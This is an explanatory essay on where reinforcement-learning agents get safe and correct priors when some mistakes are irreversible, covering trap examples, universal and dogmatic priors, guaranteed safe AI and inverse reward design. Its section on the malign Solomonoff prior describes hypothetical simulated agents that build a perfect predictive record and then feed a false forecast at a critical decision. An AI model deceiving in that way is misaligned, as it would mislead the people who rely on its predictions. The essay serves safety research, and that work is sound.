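# Who can supply a prior over environments that is both safe and correct

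## What must a prior do when some mistakes cannot be undone?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, systems learn what to do from the results of their own actions. They usually learn by trial and error, trying something, receiving a score and adjusting. This works well for board games and video games, where the system can start again after a loss, but badly where a single wrong action ends the trial, as when a surgical robot cuts an artery or a car leaves the road at speed. A system that cannot safely learn about such dangers by meeting them needs some beliefs about them before it starts. Researchers call these starting beliefs a prior. Finding a source for a good prior is partly a mathematical problem, but evidence about how animals acquire their fears and arguments about what people value are also relevant.

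### Agents, environments and beliefs

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that scores how things are going. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, uses a robot as its example. The robot acts by moving its motors and sending data over a network, and it observes through cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.

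The agent does not know which environment it is in. In the Bayesian approach it keeps a list of possible environments and gives each one a probability, which Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, reads as a degree of belief. The prior is the set of these probabilities before the agent has any evidence of its own. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into updated probabilities, the posterior. In the notation of Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the rule is

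$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

Here ν is one possible environment, w(ν) is its prior probability, and h is the history of what the agent has done and seen. The probability of h under ν is ν(h), and ξ(h) is the average of these probabilities over all environments on the list, weighted by the prior. An environment gains weight when it predicted the history better than this average and loses weight when it did worse.

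Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a corridor is clear two days in three or one day in three. It tries the corridor and finds it clear. That result had a probability of 2/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 on average across the two, so the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.67. After a second clear day it rises to 0.8.

An environment that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees, because the rule only multiplies. If two environments predict the same experience, that experience does not change their relative weights. Both facts are harmless for the robot, which can go back to the corridor every day, but they matter a great deal when an agent might get only one visit.

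### The two-button case

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of the difficulty, restated here with buttons. An agent faces a left and a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the agent keeps pressing it. The right button sends the agent to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does afterwards. A second world is identical except that the buttons are swapped. Before its first press, the agent sees nothing that distinguishes the two worlds.

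No algorithm does well in both worlds. The agent has the same information in each, so it makes its first choice the same way. If it presses left, it does perfectly in one world and is permanently ruined in the other. Choosing at random does not help. If the agent presses left with probability p, it is ruined with probability p where the left button is bad and 1 − p where the right one is, so its chance of ruin is at least a half in one of the worlds. More computing power or a better search method would not help either, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in when it chooses.

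Learning algorithms are usually judged by their regret, the value an agent loses compared with a reference policy, usually the best one for the true environment. Theorists call a problem learnable when some algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time. If total regret after T steps is about the square root of T, an agent has lost 10 points after 100 steps and 100 points after 10,000, so its average loss per step has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. In the two-button case, any algorithm has regret of at least about T/2 in at least one of the two worlds, so its average loss there stays at about 1/2 per step or more. A trap is a state that permanently deprives the agent of much of the value it could have had.

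Real buttons usually carry labels and real cliffs are visible from a distance, which is how people avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. But a warning label helps only an agent that already connects the label with danger. The agent may have learned that connection from milder cases that it survived. Otherwise, the connection has to be in the prior.

Since no policy is best in both worlds, theorists need another standard for good behavior. *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that definitions based on shrinking regret become problematic once traps are allowed, while Bayes-optimality stays well defined. A Bayes-optimal agent picks the policy with the highest average value across the environments on its list, weighted by its prior. If it gives 60% to the world where left is good, it presses left. Hutter proved that no other policy does at least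 as well as such an agent in every environment and better in at least one. This helps little in the two-button case, because always pressing left and always pressing right both meet that condition, and the prior alone determines which one the agent follows.

### Safe priors and correct priors

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. The people affected determine what counts as a catastrophe, whereas the agent's reward determines what counts as a trap. How far the judgement of catastrophe depends on human values is a separate question. A prior is safe if an agent acting on it has a high probability of avoiding catastrophe. It is correct if it gives non-negligible probability to the true environment and accurately predicts which actions are catastrophic.

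A correct prior can be unsafe. Suppose an agent can press a button or stay put. Staying put is worth 0.5. Pressing is worth 1, unless the button is a trap, in which case it is worth 0 and causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that 30% of such buttons are traps and that the agent can't tell them apart from the rest. An agent that believes exactly this values pressing at 0.7, so it presses, and 30% of the time it causes a catastrophe. An agent that wrongly believes 90% of the buttons are traps values pressing at 0.1, so it stays put and avoids the catastrophe.

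| What the agent believes | What it does | Average value | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of buttons are traps (true) | Presses | 0.70 | 30% |
| 90% are traps (false) | Stays put | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1% are traps (false) | Presses | 0.70 | 30% |
| Exactly which 30% are traps (true) | Presses only the good ones | 0.85 | 0% |

The accurate agent and the absurdly overconfident one behave identically because, with these payoffs, their choices depend only on whether their belief is above or below 50%. The fearful agent loses 0.2 of value per button on average and never finds out that it is too cautious. As long as it doesn't act, every hypothesis about the button predicts the same observations, so under Bayes' rule its belief stays at 90%, and it can remain wrong forever.

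The goal is the agent in the last row of the table, which can be both safe and correct because it knows something the others don't, perhaps that the red buttons are the bad ones. An accurate overall rate of danger was not enough. A supplier of priors has to provide information that separates the fatal buttons from the rest. Where nobody has that information, someone has to decide how much value to give up for safety.

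One could also leave the belief at 30% and lower the reward for ruin. If ruin counts as −1 rather than 0, pressing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the accurate agent does not press. This works only because somebody has already decided how bad ruin is and written that into the reward.

### Trying everything

A designer might hope to avoid all this by building an agent that makes few assumptions and learns the rest. The natural guarantee to ask for is asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The strong form requires that, in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from the situation it is in at that time. The weak form requires this only on average over time.

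This standard is undemanding because it applies "from wherever the agent then is". As *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) notes, an agent that destroys itself at the first step and collects 0 from then on meets it, since no policy could do better from there. One would expect such a lax standard to be compatible with staying alive.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 eventually either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is almost surely either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. They chose the word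 because capable agents in the real world, such as people, can ordinarily come to harm, and an agent that has lost that ability has usually lost many others. A slightly milder version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

The theorem assumes No Heaven, meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Take any plan, however foolish, and suppose the agent carries it out only finitely many times although it keeps having the chance. After the last time, there is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly so far, but in which carrying out the plan once more brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart from its experience. If it never tries the plan again, it misses that reward permanently in the second environment, which breaks the guarantee. So it must carry out the plan infinitely many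 times. The proof needs No Heaven because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum would have little to gain from another try.

If an available plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99 to the power n, which goes to zero. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot choosing between two routes. A direct route through a crowd earns about 89 points a trip on average but carries a 1% risk that somebody destroys the robot, while a slower, safe route earns 80. A robot that always takes the direct route has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points, which a robot on the safe route passes on its 112th trip.

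The theorem concerns an infinite future and does not establish when the destruction will happen. It also applies only to agents with a guarantee covering every computable environment, which no deployed system has. But it does identify the source of the danger, which is the refusal to rule out any possibility. Leike and colleagues had made the point informally four years earlier: an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. One of the three researchers who proved the destruction theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never settled the question, which means he did not meet the standard of asymptotic optimality.

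A Bayes-optimal agent can behave more like the child. Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives 0 until some unknown date, then 1 from that date on. The agent's prior puts a probability of one half on that date never arriving. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the date will never come, so another try is worth less than 0.5 and the agent stops trying for good. Stopping may be a mistake, but the prior determines when the agent stops, and a prior that was too optimistic about a deadly action would lead it to go on.

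### How learning theory avoids the problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. The most common way to ensure this is to reset the agent to its starting point periodically, as a game does, so that a fatal mistake ruins only one episode. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, includes a short proof that if such an agent faces a constant risk of entering an irreversible state, however small, it is certain to enter one eventually.

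The other common way is to consider only environments without traps. In an ergodic environment the agent eventually gets from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, and in a weakly communicating one at least one policy will take it there. Under such assumptions the prior hardly matters in the long run. Hutter showed that in ergodic environments of the standard kind, a Bayesian agent's average reward approaches the best possible if its prior gives the true environment nonzero weight. A bad prior only makes the agent take longer to get there, whereas in an environment with traps the agent cannot recover from a bad belief about the first button.

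A less visible way is to ignore past errors when computing regret. The agent then only has to do as well as possible from its present position, so falling into a trap adds nothing to its regret. Asymptotic optimality also ignores past errors.

These assumptions are reasonable for a simulator. Kosoy objects that a simulator may not reproduce every detail of the physical world, and that neither assumption suits a spacecraft or a surgical operation, where some mistakes are fatal and making many fatal mistakes in training is unacceptable. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) places practically any real system with irrevocable decisions outside the trap-free class, and mentions a slope too steep for the machine to climb back up. Cohen and colleagues add that wrongly assuming there are no traps is worse than most false assumptions. An algorithm designed for the wrong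 sort of noise often does only a little worse than expected, but one designed for a world without traps can fail completely, because its design ignores the possibility of complete failure.

### Where the beliefs could come from

Kosoy concludes that an agent cannot avoid traps without prior knowledge, and adds that somebody has that knowledge for any task a person can already do. The difficulty is getting it into the machine, and the knowledge may not exist yet for dangers that nobody has met. There are five main candidates for supplying this knowledge.

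- A bare preference for simple explanations gives more weight to environments that a short computer program can describe, and asks nobody what is dangerous.
- Designers can write down the dangers they know of as explicit rules or constraints.
- People can demonstrate safe behaviour, or answer when the agent asks for help.
- Training on human writing may pass on the warnings that people have recorded, along with their errors and omissions.
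- Evolution gave animals some of their fears, at the cost of the many that died without them.

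## Can a preference for simple explanations reveal what is fatal?

A bare preference for simple explanations is the only one of the five possible sources that doesn't require anyone to know anything about danger. Scientists rely on a similar preference when they explain observations by one law instead of a hundred coincidences. If this preference also led to true beliefs about which acts are fatal, nobody would have to supply those beliefs.

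### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the standard formal version in 1964 for predicting sequences of symbols, and Hutter later extended it to agents that act. It covers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν, the prior probability of ν is

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Each extra bit in K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, halves that environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. A world where dropped cups always fall gets more weight than one where they fall except on Tuesdays, because the exception takes more code. This weighting is called the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI starts from it and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real machine can run AIXI, because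 no program can compute K in general, so results about AIXI describe an ideal that real systems could at best approximate.

The prior is attractive because it seems neutral. It contains no designer's opinions and gives every computable environment a positive weight. Only the choice of programming language is arbitrary, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The usual answer is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a constant, the length of the translator.

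A preference for simple explanations works well for pure prediction. When a predictor with the universal prior forecasts a sequence that some program generates without randomness, its number of errors is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. A poor choice of programming language therefore adds only a fixed number of errors. Those extra errors may be tolerable in weather forecasting, but an agent near a trap may not survive even one.

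### Ten bits and a door

Suppose a robot has worked for a year in a room with a door it has never opened. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Two programs reproduce everything the robot has seen. In one, the next room gives a reward of 0.9 per step. In the other, opening the door leads to a reward of 0 forever. If the robot considers only these two programs, its decision depends on which is shorter.

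| Length of the "fatal door" program compared with the "harmless door" program | Probability that the door is fatal | Value of opening it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 0.899 | Opens it |
| 1 bit longer | 33% | 0.6 | Opens it |
| 1 bit shorter | 67% | 0.3 | Stays |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% | 0.001 | Stays |

The door is the same in every row. In most languages the fatal program would be the longer one, since it needs an extra clause for the punishment. But a language could have a very short command for "pay nothing from now on" and long commands for ordinary rooms. If that made the fatal program ten bits shorter and the harmless one ten bits longer, the odds would shift by a factor of about a million, and the robot would move from the top row to the bottom one. The invariance theorem allows such changes. The robot's year of experience doesn't help, because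 both programs predicted it equally well.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't reveal the fatal button in the two-button case either, because "left is fatal" and "right is fatal" need programs of almost the same length. Any difference comes from how the language happens to encode left and right.

### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a theorem about this weakness. The theorem starts with any computable policy, even a pointless one such as walking in circles, and any ordinary universal prior. As in Bayes' rule above, ξ is the prior's average forecast.

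They then build a threatening environment, ν. While the agent follows the policy, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there, a condition they call hell. This environment belongs to the class that the universal prior already covers. Finally, they make a new prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, by giving ν a weight of 1/2 and multiplying all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is small. Since every environment still has some weight, the dogmatic prior is also a universal prior.

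As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same experience, so under Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If ε is 1/1,024, the agent gives the threat, ν, a probability of 99.9% both at the start and after a billion uneventful steps. It values any deviation at about 0.001 at most, because a deviation earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which has a probability of only 1/1,025. So the agent keeps to the policy unless it expects the policy to earn ε or less.

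AIXI's estimate of how much its own policy will earn converges to the truth while it follows that policy, but it learns nothing reliable about the actions it avoids. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior built around a policy that gets every third digit right, AIXI earns 1/3 per step indefinitely, although flipping a coin would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, since threats about the future can't influence it.

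The language that produces this behaviour can be similar to an ordinary one. If ε is 1/1,024, a translator of at most ten bits is enough to run ordinary programs in the dogmatic language. A translator in the other direction has to be longer, because it must contain a description of the policy.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior with the opposite fault. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they define a language that scrambles the agent's actions, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Every policy then looks equally good to the agent, and it would press a fatal button as readily as any other.

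Leike and Hutter accept that both languages are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language to require instead. They describe a 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no such ranking exists. Requiring short translators to and from some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. The BayesExp algorithm does this and is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of language, but only by taking actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

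### Bayesian paranoia

A milder version of the problem, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia", arises even without a contrived language. An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, and so never learns otherwise. Choosing the language carefully will not remove the hypothesis "lifting the left arm is fatal", because it is short in any reasonable language.

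The hypothesis that lifting the arm brings the maximum reward forever is about equally short. If the two hypotheses have equal weight, their effects cancel for an agent that earns 0.5 per step. An agent earning 0.9 has 0.9 to lose and 0.1 to gain, so the bad hypothesis counts for more. For an agent earning 0.1, the good hypothesis counts for more. The agent's willingness to lift its arm therefore depends on how much reward it is earning, not on whether lifting the arm is dangerous.

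Kosoy suspects that some optimism is part of what people mean by rationality, and notes that it has worked well so far. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, but they went ahead anyway. This is weak evidence, since no one would have survived to record a catastrophe. Kosoy's other observation seems more useful here. Physicists later worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and then that a particle collider might cause a disaster. They could raise these worries because they already knew enough physics to describe a specific danger.

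### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that some of its hypotheses contain agents who would try to manipulate whoever uses it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in steps.

- The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning and reads off one part of it can therefore have a high weight.
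- Simple universes may contain intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify such a universe, its starting state and a way of reading data out of it. He puts the information in the observations behind an important decision at a million bytes or more.
- The inhabitants might work out that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. They could then arrange for the data read out of their universe to match what that person sees, so that their hypothesis gains weight, and send a false forecast when an important decision comes.
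- They can ignore most users. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on people whose programming language makes their universe cheap to describe, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together these are worth about 30 to 40 bits.

If the argument is right, a hypothesis with a perfect record could forecast that some act is safe and be wrong on the one occasion when it matters. One would expect a program that predicts accurately and then switches to false predictions to be longer than one that never switches, and so to have less weight. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to switch, because the change follows from the plans of the simulation's inhabitants, which develop as it runs.

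The exchange around *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a more serious objection. The rules for what a simple computer prints are separate from the rules for what it computes, so the inhabitants cannot discover how anyone reads their universe. In one example, they face 3⁸⁰ equally likely sets of printing rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano replies that they could send signals through many possible channels at once. He adds that the honest hypothesis has a similar difficulty, because it must pick out one camera on one planet. He thinks signals designed to stand out would be easier to pick out than that camera.

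In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants cannot simulate anyone using it. The people they could simulate would use some practical substitute, which would probably favour fast programs over slow ones, such as those that simulate whole universes. A commenter replies that one of a government's ten advisers can work out how to gain undue influence without building a copy of the government.

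Wyeth, once a sceptic, came to think that the malign prior argument has no obvious logical flaw (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). But the argument depends on a simple universe where life evolves fairly early, and whose inhabitants have a great deal of computing power and care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Xu's byte counts are guesses too, so the malign prior argument is much less secure than the dogmatic prior theorem, which is proved.

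One exchange in the comments on Wyeth's post matters even if there are no simulated schemers. A defender of the universal prior points out that a version restricted to short, fast programs still has a limit on its total prediction error. Another commenter replies that a hypothesis with goals can wait arbitrarily long before making its false prediction. The limit does not restrict when the error occurs.

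Changing the prior may not remove the problem. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful agent that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that the problem depends little on the universal prior.

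### What simplicity can supply

A preference for simplicity is very useful for extending evidence to new cases. Suppose a robot has fallen 5, 10 and 20 centimetres and measured the damage each time. A short law relating height to damage fits all three falls and predicts that a three-metre fall would destroy the robot. A law that also fits the data but makes falls above 20 centimetres harmless needs an extra clause, so it gets less weight. The robot can therefore avoid a fatal fall without first experiencing one.

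This is a good reason for theorists to keep using the universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) still starts its idealised agents from a Solomonoff prior. It relies on a guarantee that an agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. But convergence takes evidence, and the agent may meet a trap before it has enough.

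The robot also needed falls it could survive and a measure of damage, neither of which came from a preference for simple explanations. Some dangers have no mild version. If a door has never been opened and nothing like it has ever hurt anyone, the shortest program that fits the past will usually be one in which the door is ordinary. That is a sensible guess about most doors, but it would be wrong about the fatal one. The universal prior gives some weight to the true environment if a program can generate it, but that weight may be far too small to affect a decision, so the prior can fail both parts of the test for a correct prior.

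The dogmatic prior has one constructive use. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which that policy is nearly the best possible. If engineers already knew of a safe policy, they could build a dogmatic prior around it, and the agent would follow that policy as long as it expected more than ε reward from doing so. But the information about what is dangerous would then have come from the engineers.

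## Can designers write down the dangers in advance?

Engineers who know a safe policy can build a prior around it, and most engineers know much more than that. They know that water ruins the motors, where the stairs are, and how fast the arm can swing before it breaks something. They can write this down as limits on what the agent may do, as a starting policy they already trust, or as a model of the world that a checker uses to test the agent's actions.

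### Limits and forbidden states

The simplest limit is a list of states that the agent must never enter. Theorists usually express it as a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The constrained version gives the agent a cost at each step as well as a reward, and caps the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

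Here π is a policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If a designer assigns a one-time cost of 1 to ruin and no cost to anything else, the limit d is roughly the highest chance of ruin the designer will accept.

In the earlier button example, pressing is worth 0.7 on average, staying put is worth 0.5, and 30% of such buttons are fatal. Lowering the reward for ruin stopped the agent from pressing, but the designer had to guess how large a penalty would do it. A cost limit lets the designer state the acceptable risk directly. Oddly, though, if the limit is a 5% chance of ruin, the best policy is to press at random one time in six, since a sixth of 30% is 5%. The agent then earns 0.53 on average. A designer who wants no risk of ruin has to set the limit to zero, and then the agent never presses.

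The costs identify the ruinous states, but the agent still has to work out which actions lead to them. A robot banned from falling downstairs needs to predict that a wet floor at the top of the stairs is dangerous, and that prediction has to come from the rest of its prior or from falls it has survived. Omissions are a bigger worry, because a state the designer never thought of has a cost of zero, so the agent treats it like one the designer examined and found harmless.

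### A policy that designers already trust

Designers who cannot list every danger may still know a policy that avoids them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe the simplest way to use such a policy, which is to let the agent take an action only if the trusted policy has already taken it in the same state. They think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. The environment may also change and make a previously safe action unsafe.

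An agent that never departs from the trusted policy cannot improve on it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a compromise that engineers use, called the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. A checker tests whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, and hands control to the backup if it could not. A drone could then fly an unusual route as long as it could always still land.

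This arrangement requires knowing what is recoverable instead of knowing every danger, which is easier for a drone over an empty field than for a drug that nobody has taken. The checker still needs a model of the environment to judge what is recoverable. The arrangement does not help in the two-button case, because a checker that cannot distinguish the buttons cannot identify which press is beyond recovery.

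### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose putting that model at the centre of a three-part design. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. The world model serves as a prior over environments, and the specification serves as a danger prior, the part of a prior that marks certain actions or things as catastrophic.

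They rank world models and specifications by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0, where the only assumptions are those contained in the training data, through black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proven to agree with the laws of physics. The top level, 5, has no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in all contexts. The levels in between include hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a guarantee that a robot will not collide with anything.

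A world model doesn't have to be exact. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The calculation accounts for the model's errors, but to supply ε, somebody has to estimate how often the model will be wrong in situations that may not have occurred yet.

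The model can also leave some details unspecified. It can list a set of possible behaviours for a human being without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe under every one. The co-author's reply to critics calls this kind of model a sound over-approximation. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature.

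Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, thinks that such models are out of reach for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

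Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would take a simulation of an entire human body over several years, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. One reader of Dickson's post answers that the proposals are narrower than this, and include machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. That seems right, and much more feasible, but a list of pathogens protects only against the ones already on it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to observe.

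Their general reply is that any plan for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes these explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models are possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI system could have an accurate model that nobody can read. They allow elsewhere that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of human behaviour.

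The most practical defence is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a conservative policy when they diverge. This helps when trouble builds up gradually, as with an overheating engine, but not when the first surprise is fatal. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who otherwise calls the feasibility claims "risible", approves of monitoring but points out that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary. Another commenter on the post asks how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

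ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills.

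His successor as director published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page confirms that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead. Existing projects continue, and the programme ends in late 2027.

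ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they do not show that the critics were right about modelling the physical world. But the programme has moved to the area where the critics' objection is weakest. A computer program is a formal object, and a proof about it needs fewer assumptions about the outside world than a proof about a virus. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software as an addition to other safety work, not a substitute for it.

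### What written knowledge is good for

Other people can read the knowledge that designers write down, which is an advantage over the universal prior. A biased programming language in the universal prior can make an agent fear a harmless door, and there is no list of dangers that someone could check to find the bias. If a designer writes that a robot arm must stay below two metres per second, a colleague can ask why, test the figure and change it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the public to have a say in how much risk a specification allows, which requires a written specification.

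Designers can also use explicit theory to predict dangers that nobody has experienced. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers can now calculate what load would make a bridge collapse before anyone builds it. But bridge builders learned part of this theory from earlier collapses, all of which society survived.

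The main objection, made by Cohen and Hutter, is that designers can't feasibly define the set of all bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment. If they could, they could hard-code an agent to avoid them. One difficulty is the number of possibilities. A designer who knows that each of 100 household chemicals is safe alone still has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 combinations of three to consider. Some dangers are also unknown to the designer, so they can't be listed.

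A designer could try one general rule, such as "do not harm anyone", which also covers the unknown cases. The designer must then define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it and what happens next, so the rule would need a very detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about borderline cases.

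An incomplete list is still useful for the dangers it covers, but it becomes harmful when the agent treats it as complete. Cohen and Hutter respond with an agent that assumes it is in the worst environment it finds plausible. Another approach keeps the designer's instructions and changes how the agent interprets them.

### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward that encourages reaching the target and driving on dirt, and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

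They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as a clue to what Alice wants, and a clue only about the places she had in mind when she wrote it. Let r* be the reward that Alice really intends, r̃ the one she wrote down, M the setting she was thinking of, and ξ a route. The robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \text{ chosen under } \tilde r \text{ in } M \,\right]\big)$$

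So Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in M that she would really like. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible r*, given the reward she wrote.

Suppose she can write only "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass", β is 5, and the behaviour she wants is worth 1 to her and the other behaviour 0. She then writes the reward she means 99.3% of the time. If the robot starts out treating the two preferences as equally likely and reads "prefer dirt", it becomes 99.3% sure that she prefers dirt.

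Lava is different because M contains none. The robot would have behaved the same way in M whatever value she wrote for lava, so the written value is no evidence about what she thinks of lava, and the robot's belief about it stays at its prior. The same rule kept an agent from learning about an unopened door, but here it is useful because the robot correctly concludes that it does not know.

The robot still has to act on its uncertainty. If it considers values of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely, the average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward would cross the lava whenever that was the shorter way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The worst value here is −10, so the robot goes round the lava.

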